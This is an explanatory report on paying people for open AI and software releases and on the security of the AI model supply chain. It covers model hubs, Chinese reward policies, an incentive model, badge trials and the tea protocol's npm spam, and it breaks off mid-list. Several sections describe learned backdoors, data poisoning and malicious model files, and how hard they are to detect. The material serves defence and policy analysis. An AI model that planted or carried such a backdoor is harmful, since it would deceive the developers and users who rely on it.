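# Rewards for Open AI Releases and the Security of the AI Supply Chain

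## How open models are shared and how they can be tampered with

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone who has them can run the model, study it or train it further. Some developers also release the training data and code. People share these models on model hubs, which are similar to package registries for reusable code, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

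Publishing in these places has mostly brought reputation rather than pay, but governments, platforms and crypto projects have begun to change that. China's State Council, for instance, has encouraged universities to count open-source work towards course credit and staff evaluation, and other schemes offer badges, tokens or money. All of these are forms of contribution credit, a reward for publishing or contributing openly. Such rewards may encourage reviewing and documentation, which few people do for free, but they may also attract careless or hostile material that other people then build on.

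Hugging Face is by far the largest model hub. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026. A repository is the page that holds a model's files and description. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted 752,269 in July 2024, compared with about 41,000 on the second-largest hub.

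The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive announced the price of $12,930,300,000 on 3 September and promised that the site would stay open to every model builder (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). In October, US Justice Department officials were reportedly asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). As of 4 December, the deal still needed regulators' clearance (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*). Ownership matters because whoever runs the hub decides what to scan, which popularity metrics to show beside a model, and whether to pay uploaders.

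### From training data to application

Developers train models on text, images or code, much of it from the public web and from datasets published by others. Anyone who can edit those sources can change what a model learns. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a US intelligence research programme on tampered models, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all of this material.

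Training turns the data into a base model. The people who can alter the model at this step are the developer's staff and anyone who breaks into the developer's systems.

Others then make derivative models from the released model. They fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples), quantize it (store its numbers less precisely, so that it fits on a smaller computer), merge it with another model, or train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to it. Whoever does this can change anything in their copy before publishing it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces these family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had eighteen direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Two of the fine-tuned models had further descendants,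 and the family grew to 147 models over five generations. Outside developers contributed many of them.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed Hugging Face's complete download history and found that groups that convert other people's models into more convenient formats, three in particular, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Someone who believes they are running a model straight from DeepSeek or Meta may well have a copy that passed through an intermediary.

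The uploader controls the repository on the hub and can replace its files later, as can anyone who obtains the uploader's password or access token. The last step is the application, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. Its developer picks a model, adds ordinary code libraries and often leaves little record of the earlier steps. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face. Only 2,008 included an explicit list of their models, and only 308 directly mentioned a dataset.

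### How a model differs from a code package

Someone who installs an npm package can, at least in principle, read its code. If a new version of a date-formatting tool starts contacting an unknown server, a reviewer can find the lines responsible. Few users look, and publishers often compress code until it is barely legible, but a determined reviewer can still read it.

A sceptic can often also check a package by rebuilding it from the public source and comparing the result with the file on the registry. The closest equivalent to source for a model is its training data and training code, and the data is usually missing. Among the heavily downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues examined by hand, the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Even with the data, rebuilding a model costs about as much as the original training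 and rarely produces identical weights, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of tampering.

A code package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it. Whether a model file can do something similar depends on its format. Zhao and colleagues classified fifteen formats in 2024. Five of them, all ways of saving Python objects, can run arbitrary code while the computer loads the file. Another four, from the TensorFlow and Keras toolkits, can do so under some conditions. The researchers knew of no way to do it with the remaining six. These include Safetensors, which allows only numerical data, and GGUF, a common format for running language models at home. The six formats have an advantage over a typical code package in this respect, but it is limited, since the five malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 were all GGUF files.

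A model's origins are harder to trace than a software package's dependencies. A package that lists its dependencies incorrectly tends to break, but a model works just as well if its uploader doesn't name the model it was built from. Ma and colleagues could read library dependencies straight from files, but for models and datasets they had to rely largely on what uploaders had written. Even so, they found that 42.8% of the models in their collection depended on other models. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) uses the same kind of uploader-supplied information to map the links between software, models and datasets, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research that found dependencies between models "often implicit and poorly tracked". When a bad package is discovered, a registry can list the packages that depend on it, but a model hub's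 list of dependent models is only as reliable as the information uploaders provided.

### Why nobody can review parameters line by line

A programmer can work out what a line of code means, but a single parameter has no meaning by itself because the model's behaviour comes from all of its parameters acting together. The number of parameters is also large. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion by Longpre and colleagues' estimate, though the median was only 406 million. Comparing versions is less useful for models than for code, because a malicious change to a program may show up as a few altered lines, whereas even harmless fine-tuning can slightly change nearly every parameter in a model.

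Auditors therefore tend to test a model's behaviour by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. This works badly against a learned backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input (the trigger), because the auditor doesn't know which input to try.

Early evidence suggests that an AI can sometimes detect tampering by reading a model's parameters directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, the raw parameters of small language models as plain text and did not let it run code. Astra identified the tampered model in all ten runs when the poisoning had happened during the original training, and in seven out of ten when it had happened during later fine-tuning. With malicious adapters, it was right in 23 out of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described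 the malicious behaviour. This method could help flag suspect models, but the models tested were small, and a warning is hard to act on without an explanation of what is wrong.

Another experiment by the same team helps explain the gap. Astra and a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, each translated a game-playing network back into a readable program that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. But Astra had written that network, number by number, from a plan much like a program. The researchers also trained networks on three games of their own design in the ordinary way, which is how models on a hub are trained. From these, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the game worked.

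*Weight Oracles* (2026) treats as an open question whether a language model can learn to describe what another network has learned. It notes that existing tools cannot easily detect a hidden backdoor unless someone already knows the trigger. Statistical checks on parameters are fast, but Reese and colleagues report that they work best on smaller models, with clean reference models for comparison, and are much less effective on large ones.

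### Malware, backdoors and poisoned data

The vocabulary in this field is muddled. Zhao and colleagues, for example, use "code poisoning" for ordinary malware. Such terms cover three different harms, and a defence against one can be useless against another.

Malicious code in a model repository is malware shipped with or inside the model's files. For example, when a student loads an image classifier she has downloaded, a hidden program could copy the passwords saved in her browser, even if the classifier works perfectly. Zhao and colleagues monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets on a copy of Hugging Face and found 91 malicious models and 9 datasets with malicious loading scripts. Some of the code stole browser passwords. This kind of tampering harms the computer that loads the file, and scanners can search for the malicious program.

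A learned backdoor is stored in the model's parameters, so there is no separate program to find, and saving the model in a numbers-only format does not remove it. For example, an AI system that watches a network for intruders might work well but let through any traffic carrying an attacker's hidden mark. Reese and colleagues give an example of this kind.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone places material in training data to change what a model learns. Suppose a public collection of product reviews contains planted entries praising one brand, and a dozen companies train shopping assistants on it. The assistants may all favour that brand, although nobody tampered with them directly.

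People confuse data poisoning with backdoors, probably because poisoned data can produce a learned backdoor. But poisoned data may only skew or spoil a model, and someone who has a model's parameters can plant a backdoor without altering anyone else's dataset. A malicious loading script in a dataset is malware, and the data itself may be sound.

Incident reports from registries and hubs mostly concern malware, while most knowledge of learned backdoors comes from laboratories, where researchers plant them. A low count of infected files on a hub is therefore weak evidence about how many of its models have backdoors.

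### Bad work without bad intent

Most problems with the models on a hub involve no attacker. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card, the document meant to explain what a model does and how well. A model's card is on average roughly twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Many models are hardly used. Of the 1.88 million Hugging Face models in Longpre and colleagues' study, the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

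The line between a flawed model and a tampered one is sometimes blurry, because models learn false shortcuts on their own. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a model whose training images always show cows in front of grass may come to associate the two. They call such faults "natural" trojans, because an attacker who discovers one can potentially exploit it just like a planted trigger.

A reward that attracts ten thousand hasty uploads makes the hub harder to search and perhaps harder to police, but it does not by itself create any backdoors. Whether anyone is harmed depends on several further steps.

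### From reward to harm

Laid out in order, the argument that contribution credit endangers open-weight AI runs like this:

1. The reward leads people to publish more, or brings in people who would not otherwise have published.
2. The extra releases outrun the people and tools that screen them, or the reward creates false trust, as when users take a badge or a high download count for a sign of safety.
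3. Developers adopt releases that they would otherwise have passed over.
4. Some of those releases contain malicious code, a learned backdoor or poisoned data, and somebody suffers for it.

The argument depends on every step being true, and some steps could have the opposite effect. If rewards went to reviewers, or required good documentation and a provenance record (verifiable information about who made a file, from what and how), more money could lead to better screening.

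Attackers also complicate the first link, because someone who wants to steal passwords already has a motive and doesn't need a reward such as course credit. A reward scheme could still help such a person by increasing the number of uploads to hide among, or by offering an easy way to look trustworthy. Evidence about screening, trust and adoption should therefore count for more than a rise in releases alone.

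Model hubs offer little direct evidence on the first step, because the largest hub has not paid for popularity. Fortune (2026) quoted Eric Hartford, who made the open-weight model Dolphin, regretting that Hugging Face had never found a way for creators to earn money from their work. The closest examples of what happens when publishing does pay come from package registries, where outside projects tied payments to open-source code.

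## Rewards for releasing models and data: policies, theory and trials

The most prominent official call for rewards of this kind comes from China. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's executive branch, issued *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a plan for bringing AI into nearly every part of the economy by 2035. Such "opinions" are government instructions that give ministries and provinces a direction and leave most of the detail to them.

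In paragraph 11, the State Council calls for "evaluation and incentive mechanisms for open-source AI contributions". It encourages universities to count such contributions towards students' course credit and to recognise them when judging academic staff's achievements. It does not define a contribution, so one university could give credit only for changes that an established project has accepted, while another could give it for any upload. These two rules would have very different effects on a model hub.

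In paragraph 8, the State Council wants people to explore compensating data suppliers, or sharing revenue with them, according to the value their data contributes. This may not stop bad data from earning money, because it is hard to work out what one dataset added to a model trained on thousands of them. A dataset that plants a learned backdoor may also look valuable, because the model can still do well on every input that lacks the trigger.

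The State Council addresses security in paragraph 14, where it asks for stronger protection of algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications. The risks it lists include opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias, but not backdoors or poisoned data. It also does not make the rewards in paragraph 11 conditional on any security check.

### What universities and ministries have done since

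Little is documented, and the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), the obvious place for a national rule on course credit, contains none. The ministry issued the plan in April with four other national bodies and based it explicitly on the State Council's Opinions. The closest passage concerns "AI learning communities", which are to pool open-source courses, "carry out achievement certification" and encourage teachers and students to take part in open-source development. The ministry does not explain what the certificates would be for, or whether they would count towards a degree or promotion. It wants learners to be able to bank credits, but for AI literacy courses aimed at groups outside ordinary degree programmes. The plan's security measures mostly concern the content that educational models produce, leaks of private information, and cheating.

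Shanghai has been more specific. The municipal government's *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案* (2025), a plan for the city's open-source sector from December 2025 to December 2028, proposes to "explore" counting open-source contributions in student prizes, job recommendations and the assessment of research teams. It also proposes counting them when universities recommend students for postgraduate places without the entrance examination. The city encourages companies it owns to treat contributions as an important consideration in promotions and performance reviews. The words "explore" and "encourage" don't oblige anyone to make these changes. A postgraduate place or a promotion is a much bigger prize than a badge, so people will presumably work harder for it, by honest or dishonest means.

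The same plan has a section on supply-chain risk. The city wants better protection for important open-source platforms, full backups of key AI projects, and outside firms that can analyse what software contains and trace its origin. It also promotes a national standard for software bills of materials, which are lists of a program's components. These measures are sensible but separate from the rewards. The education commission leads on student credit, while the economic commission and the internet regulator handle supply-chain risk, and a student's contribution can earn credit without passing any supply-chain checks.

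Universities themselves have mostly reported on teaching. Beijing Institute of Technology's *BIT's case study selected for 2025 Open Source Education Collection* (2025) describes a project with the technology company Baidu in which students had 282 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) merged, meaning that the project's maintainers accepted them. The education ministry's postgraduate department also guides a national contest in open-source operating systems. The organisers partnered with the OpenAtom Foundation, China's main open-source foundation, for the 2026 contest and promised tasks based on industry's real needs, according to the Chinese Society of Academic Degrees and Graduate Education's *第三届中国研究生操作系统开源创新大赛暨开放原子大赛操作系统专项赛邀请函* (2026).

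Much of this began before the Opinions. *Open Source Software Development Basics and Practice Course at Peking University*, a company post by Didi Tech, describes a for-credit graduate course that started in 2020, with 32 hours of lectures and 24 hours of project work. *Open Source Education*, a chapter of a report on Chinese open source in 2024, quotes Jin Zhuanglong, then the industry minister, calling for evaluation systems that would count open-source work toward employees' career advancement and students' academic recognition. By then the OpenAtom Foundation had set up pilot groups with several universities to work on this. The State Council was therefore endorsing an existing idea, and it would be difficult to show that the Opinions caused any particular rise in student uploads.

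### What different schemes count

The effect of a reward depends on what a contributor has to do to get it. Beijing Institute of Technology reported merged pull requests, which are easy to count and come with some quality control because a maintainer has to accept each one. Maintainers usually get no reward for this work. Contributors can upload a new model to a hub without anyone's approval, so a scheme that counted uploads would lack this check.

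City governments also set themselves targets for the number of open-source projects. Beijing aims to cultivate ten projects with international influence and thirty domestic "star" projects by 2028, according to a Xinhua report by Yang, *北京将实现100个行业大模型落地应用*. Shanghai's plan targets more than 200 high-quality projects and three million developers by 2027. Song, a working open-source engineer who broadly welcomes both plans, compared them in *AI Infra Open Source in China* and worried that such targets would "induce packaging, migration, and short-term hype". In his account, Chinese open-source campaigns of the past decade repeatedly produced good figures for projects, events and certificates without building a comparably strong community. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement.

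Downloads are the clearest example of a popularity metric that leads to official recognition. In July 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization invited organisations to submit open models and datasets (*上海市经济信息化委关于征集本市2025年度人工智能开源社区与开源产品的通知*, 2025). Each product needed at least 10,000 downloads across all platforms, and applicants had to supply evidence of its influence, such as screenshots of downloads, likes and copies. That is a demanding threshold on a site like Hugging Face, where fewer than half of all models reach 200 downloads. The commission also asked for documentation and evidence that people were using the product, but not for a security test or any account of where a model came from.

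Later that month, the commission announced awards of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) for open-source communities with significant achievements, and for models and datasets with "high download rates, excellent performance, and significant impact". The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) lists these among a dozen measures. Applicants to the July call had to be organisations registered in Shanghai and accept legal responsibility for the truth of their application. These requirements would be awkward for an anonymous attacker, but not for a careless company.

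Other schemes base rewards on sales. Beijing plans to reward the first commercial version of an open-source project that meets a need in a key industry, paying a percentage of what the customer actually paid. For data, Zhongguancun Science City's *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*, a draft that the Beijing technology district put out for comment in early 2025, offered dataset suppliers up to 30% of the sale price, capped at 3 million yuan. The amount would depend on the dataset's size, quality and results in use, and the buyer had to be an unrelated company. A sale is harder to fake than a download, and requiring an unrelated buyer removes the easiest way to fake one. But a buyer can be satisfied with a poisoned dataset as long as its effects stay hidden. Zhou (2026) reported in *工业和信息化部启动工业数据筑基行动* that the national industry ministry has since encouraged local governments to support industrial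 datasets with special funds and awards, and wants an open-source zone for industrial data on a national AI platform.

A scheme can also count a package's dependents, the other packages that need it to work. The best-known attempt is the tea protocol, a crypto project that paid tokens partly on this basis. The academic equivalent is citations, which take years to accumulate and provide only a modest reward for openness. In *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage*, Piwowar and Vision (2013) studied 10,555 papers on gene activity and found that those with public data received about 9% more citations than comparable papers without it.

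Teachers face a smaller version of the same problem when they mark group projects. *OpenRank contribution evaluation method and empirical study in open-source course* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring each student using the network of who collaborates with whom on a project. This captures more than a count of code changes, but the score still comes from recorded activity.

The main alternative is expert review. In China's Open Source Promotion Plan, a summer programme, open-source communities published 561 tasks in 2024. More than 2,500 students signed up and 518 were accepted. Of these, 455 satisfied their mentors, the communities and the organisers, according to *Open Source Education*. Contests also rely on judges, and can pay well. The top prize in a Hangzhou competition was 1 million yuan, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou launches global AI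 open-source competition with generous prize pool* (2026).

Experts still have to decide what to look for. For one task in the operating-system contest, *第三届中国研究生操作系统开源创新大赛暨开放原子大赛操作系统专项赛赛题* (2026) gives 30 points for innovation, 25 for completeness, 25 for improved performance and only 10 for code quality, so students have reason to put most of their work into the first three.

Guangdong province funds open-source communities based on their running costs, not their downloads. Under the Guangdong Department of Industry and Information Technology's *广东省工业和信息化厅关于组织开展2026年人工智能与机器人产业创新发展资金开源相关项目入库工作的通知* (2025), the province repays up to 30% of the past year's running costs, to a maximum of 8 million yuan, for at most five open-source communities or support centres. An outside auditor must confirm the costs. Experts compare the applications, and officials then visit at least 30% of those that pass.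 Communities must have access controls, update their code regularly and fix vulnerabilities, and the application form asks how they manage code security. A community can't get a bigger grant by uploading more models, but the amount does depend on spending, and an audit can confirm that a community spent the money without showing that it spent it well.

This kind of review is hard to scale. The summer programme had 168 communities to help judge 518 students, but no panel can judge the work of three million developers. Organisers of more ambitious schemes are therefore more tempted to rely on counts instead.

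Governments can also be tempted to act quickly. In March 2026 several Chinese districts rushed to subsidise work on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people instruct AI agents through ordinary chat apps. The Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) describes a draft in which Shenzhen's Longgang district offered free deployment services and other help. Three days later a district of Hefei proposed up to 10 million yuan for eligible projects, according to Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*. Cheng's *China's OpenClaw push* (2026) notes that the subsidies came out alongside official warnings about the software. This suggests that officials promoting a technology and officials worrying about it can work separately, much as they do in Shanghai's plan, though it does not mean the subsidised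 projects were unsafe.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

For example, when nobody gains from a high download count, most downloads come from people who want to try the model, so the count gives some indication of how useful they expect it to be. Once a model can qualify for official recognition with 10,000 downloads, the uploader has a reason to seek downloads from anyone, including people with no use for the model. The incentive is strongest near the threshold, so a company with 9,000 downloads has good reason to seek another thousand, while one with two million doesn't need any more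 to qualify.

Inflated download counts would also mislead people who have never heard of the award, because users look at the same count when they choose a model. This is the false trust in the second step of the argument from reward to harm.

Goodhart's law is a warning that rewarding a measure can make it less reliable, but it doesn't specify by how much. Some measures remain much more reliable than others. An audited sale to an unrelated buyer is far harder to fake than a screenshot of a download counter, which can be faked with almost no effort.

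### When the measure is honest and care still falls

A reward for releasing models can do harm even if nobody cheats. For example, a developer might respond by publishing twenty genuine models a year instead of ten, but spend half as long checking each one.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a job with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores, and the teachers may then drill pupils in the tested skills and neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which is also part of their job.

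A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, illustrates the logic. A contributor chooses an amount of visible output, *q*, such as the number of models she releases, and an amount of care that nobody sees, *c*, such as checking where her training data came from. Each unit of output earns her *b*. Each unit of care is worth *v* to her, perhaps because she takes pride in her work. Her total reward is *bq* + *vc*.

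The burden of her effort is ½(*q*² + *c*² + 2γ*qc*). Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of work is more tiring than the last. The number γ (gamma), between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If γ is positive, more output makes care harder, as when she has to fit both into the same free evenings, and if it is negative, each makes the other easier.

She does best by adding output until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, and likewise for care. This gives two equations:

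*b* = *q* + γ*c*

*v* = *c* + γ*q*

Solving them gives:

*q* = (*b* − γ*v*)/(1 − γ²)

*c* = (*v* − γ*b*)/(1 − γ²)

The formula for care multiplies the reward for output, *b*, by −γ. If γ is positive, raising *b* lowers care, even though the contributor values care as much as before.

| Case | *b* | *v* | γ | Output *q* | Care *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work competes for time | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
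| Same, with a higher reward for output | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Same, with a higher reward for both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each kind of work helps the other | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Same, with a higher reward for output | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the two kinds of work compete, a 50% rise in the reward for output doubles output and halves care, so care per unit of output falls to a quarter of what it was. The scheme would look like a great success to anyone who saw only the release count.

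If γ is −0.5, the same rise in the reward increases both. This could happen if a contributor used a publishing tool that automatically recorded how she built each model, so that releasing and documenting were nearly the same job. A scheme's effect therefore depends on the sign of γ for the people it reaches, which nobody has measured for model uploaders. It is probably positive for a student with a deadline, but may well be negative for a company that already has an automated release process.

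In the model, a newcomer who values care half as much (*v* = 0.5, with γ still at 0.5) does no checking even at the original reward of 1. If a higher reward draws in many people like this, average care falls even if the existing contributors don't change their habits.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important part of a job cannot be measured, it may be best to pay little or nothing extra for the part that can. A fixed salary leaves the worker no reason to neglect the unmeasured part. Another solution is to assign the hard-to-measure work to separate staff. For open AI, these solutions might mean giving maintainers a flat grant, or paying reviewers separately from the people who publish. Making care visible would also help, because the scheme could then reward it directly. In the table, output and care each go up by half when both rewards rise together.

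All this concerns careless contributors, not attackers. But carelessness could still help an attacker, because poisoned data spreads more easily among developers who don't check where their data came from.

### Trials of badges for shared data

Scientific journals have tested a very small reward for openness. In January 2014 *Psychological Science* began offering to print a badge, a small icon, on articles whose authors put their data in a public archive. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) compared the journal's articles from before and after the change with those in four other psychology journals without badges.

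Before the badges, under 3% of the journal's articles reported open data. Afterwards 23% did, and the share reached 39% in the first half of 2015. The share stayed low in the other four journals.

The researchers also checked whether the data were really there. Authors sometimes reported open data when the files were missing or incomplete. Data were more likely to be available, correct, usable and complete when an article had a badge than when it reported open data without one. So the reward did not lead authors to post large numbers of empty files. Having to meet stated criteria for the badge may have made authors more careful, or the more careful authors may have been the ones who applied.

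This was not a randomised experiment, and some authors might have started sharing anyway. *Psychological Science* introduced other reforms at the same time, including new requirements to disclose methods, and psychologists were arguing about findings that other laboratories could not repeat. But sharing stayed flat at the other journals, so a general change in the field is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

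A later trial did use random assignment and found no effect. In *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) divided 160 articles in a medical journal into two groups of 80. Authors in one group received an email offering a badge for sharing their data, and the others received an email without the offer. Each group shared two datasets.

The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few datasets. The odds ratio was 0.9, close to no difference, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 9, so a modest benefit is still possible. An effect as large as the one at *Psychological Science* is very unlikely in this setting, because a 39% sharing rate would have meant about 31 datasets in the badge group instead of two.

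The gap may exist partly because medical researchers often hold patient records that they cannot simply post online, and a badge does not solve that problem. A single email is also weaker than a policy that every author and reader of a journal knows about. If these explanations are right, a badge mostly helps people who were already willing and able to share, and a university that adds a line about open source to its prize rules may see little change.

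Available data is also not always enough to reproduce a paper's results. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021), in *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges at the journal Psychological Science*, tried to reproduce the published results of 25 articles with badges from their shared data. They succeeded without help for nine articles and with the original authors' help for another six. The remaining ten were not fully reproducible, in three cases because the authors gave no substantive reply. The problems came mainly from unclear descriptions of the analysis, which the badge did not cover, and the errors did not appear to affect the articles' conclusions.

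These results count somewhat against the more pessimistic reading of the multitask model, since data quality did not fall as sharing rose. But badges are a poor test of that model. An author can earn only one open-data badge per article, and articles take months to write, so no one can collect many badges quickly. The badges also brought no money, and psychologists have no obvious motive to plant something harmful in their data. A scheme that pays for every upload would change all of these conditions.

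### The case for paying contributors

The argument for rewards starts from how little open work pays compared with what it is worth. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the world's widely used open-source code once would cost about $4.15 billion. If the code did not exist and every company that uses it had to build its own, the cost would be about $8.8 trillion. Five percent of the developers produced 96% of that value. The larger figure is a rough indication because it assumes that companies would replace everything they use, but the gap is enormous even if that figure is several times too high.

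In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to look after packages, 60% of maintainers were unpaid. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. Tidelift has a commercial interest in this result, and companies may prefer to pay maintainers who are already careful. Still, the result is what one would expect if pay gives maintainers more time for the work. The worked example leaves out this effect because it holds the cost of effort fixed. A grant that lets a maintainer give up her day job makes both output and care easier, and could raise both even if they compete for her time.

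It matters what contributors are paid for, because most avoid security work if left to choose. Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues (2020), in *Report on the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey*, found that respondents spent an average of only 2.27% of their contribution time on security and had little wish to spend more. Money also ranked low among their reasons for contributing. Paying for each release would give them more reason to do work they already enjoy, while paying for audits, fixes to old vulnerabilities or provenance records would support work that few of them choose to do unpaid.

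For models, an obvious trial would be to pay the groups whose converted copies make up over a fifth of recent Hugging Face downloads. They would be paid to document each conversion and check it against the original. This would reach far more users than paying thousands of students to upload something new, and it would be much cheaper to supervise.

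## What happened when npm packages earned crypto tokens

The tea protocol, which began its rewards in February 2024, is the closest thing to a natural experiment on paying people to publish. It rewarded packages on npm and other registries that had no relationship with tea. Researchers can compare publishing before and after the rewards began. They can also identify the packages that took part, because each contains a file the scheme required, so they don't have to infer the reward's effect from timing alone.

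Max Howell and Timothy Lewis founded tea. Howell had created Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, but had made no money from it, and the company relied on that story when it promised to pay open-source developers. It raised about $17 million from investors, according to *What happened to tea* (2026).

### How tea calculated the reward

To join, a developer linked a tea account to the GitHub account that held the package's code and added a small file, tea.yaml, to the package. The package then received a score called teaRank, and tea distributed tokens every day in proportion to packages' scores.

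tea modelled the score on PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the links that lead to it. Dependents took the place of links, and indirect dependents counted too. If a charting tool needs a colour library, and an accounting program needs the charting tool, both of them raise the colour library's score. Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2025), in *Spilling the Tea*, the fullest study of the scheme, note that tea did not publish the exact formula.

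One of the formula's two defences against spam limited how much influence a highly ranked package could pass to its dependencies, the packages it relied on. It could pass on only a fixed share, κ (kappa), divided equally among them. If κ were 40%, for example, a package with 100 units of influence and two dependencies would give each of them 20 units. If its owner added 38 worthless packages of his own as dependencies, each of the 40 would get 1 unit.

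As its other defence, tea tracked the width and depth of the tree of dependents below each registered package to detect suspicious growth. *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) reports that tea flagged packages that passed secret thresholds. But package names were still free to register, and adding a dependency took one line in a file, so dependents remained very easy to produce.

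tea also planned to use human reviewers, or "tea tasters", who would stake tokens on packages they vouched for. Phylum's *Digital Detritus*, a security company's report from April 2024, doubts that such reviewers could keep up. It adds that a spammer could apparently become a reviewer under another name and earn rewards for approving his own spam.

### The first flood

tea started with a trial version whose tokens had no value. Participants also collected points, which tea planned to make redeemable later for real tokens or other benefits. The company reported nearly 200,000 sign-ups in the first week.

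Some participants tried to claim other people's work by sending hundreds of pull requests to popular GitHub projects. The requests would have added a tea.yaml file that named the sender as an owner. Howell called this "disgusting and counter productive", according to *Tea.xyz spam plagues npm and RubyGems package registries*, a report from the security company Socket.

Others published packages of their own. Phylum counted 500 to 1,000 new npm packages on a normal day and more than seven times the usual number at the peak. Many were copies of existing packages with random words for names. By April, tea had 13,375 registered npm packages, compared with 301 from RubyGems (the registry for Ruby), 238 from PyPI and 141 from the registry for Rust. Packages on all four could earn the same reward, so the response must have depended heavily on the registry, although Phylum doesn't say why npm differed.

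A single developer published 13,995 of the packages through several accounts, according to Sonatype's *Devs flood npm with 10000 packages to reward themselves with tea tokens*. He told Sonatype, which also sells security tools, that he had wanted to see whether many dependencies would raise his package in the search rankings, and that he had earned nothing from tea.

The spam continued through the summer. *Massive Automated Spam Campaign Abuses GitHub to Flood npm Registry* (Gooding, 2024) described thousands more packages arriving within a week in July. In August, Phylum's *The Great npm Garbage Patch* (2024) estimated that 68.66% to 74.67% of the more than 890,000 packages that had first appeared on npm since February were tea spam, or 613,000 to 667,000 packages. Phylum based the estimate on a random sample of 900 packages, which it checked by hand.

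### A census of npm

Wyss and colleagues worked more systematically, using their own copy of npm, which they had kept for more than five years. They saved packages as people uploaded them, so they could also see packages that npm had since removed. Their snapshot of 17 March 2025 held 3,884,532 packages. Of these, 50,953 contained a tea.yaml file and could therefore earn tokens. Another 484,595 depended directly or indirectly on a registered package.

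Registered packages and their dependents together make up 13.8% of npm, but that figure is a poor measure of tea's appeal. Most of the dependents were not part of the scheme and only relied, often through a chain of other packages, on one of a few popular packages whose owners had registered. Only seven of the roughly 16,300 npm packages with more than 100,000 downloads a week were registered.

The researchers judged 207,101 of the tea-related packages to be spam. These made up about 5% of the snapshot and included 98.6% of the registered packages.

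| | Likely spam | Likely legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| All tea-related packages | 207,101 | 328,447 |
| Registered for tokens | 50,251 | 702 |
| Accounts that published them | 5,442 | 154,921 |
| Packages per account | about 38 | about 2 |
| Packages with a unique arrangement of files | 2.68% | 73.64% |

Only 30 accounts had packages in both groups. The researchers also found 227 groups of accounts whose packages depended on one another. These groups produced 88.3% of the spam. The most productive had 157 accounts and 38,064 packages, while another had 16,815 packages from only 18 accounts. The researchers think many of these were Sybil accounts, meaning that one person or team ran several of them. The dependency links are consistent with that, but they can't show how many people were involved.

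### Could an honest package be caught?

Nobody can read 535,548 packages by hand, so Wyss and colleagues used a filter. It counted a package as spam if it met all three of these conditions:

1. Its author first published it in 2024 or later.
2. It had no more than 350 downloads a week.
3. It contained a tea.yaml file, or it depended on a package that the filter had already classed as spam.

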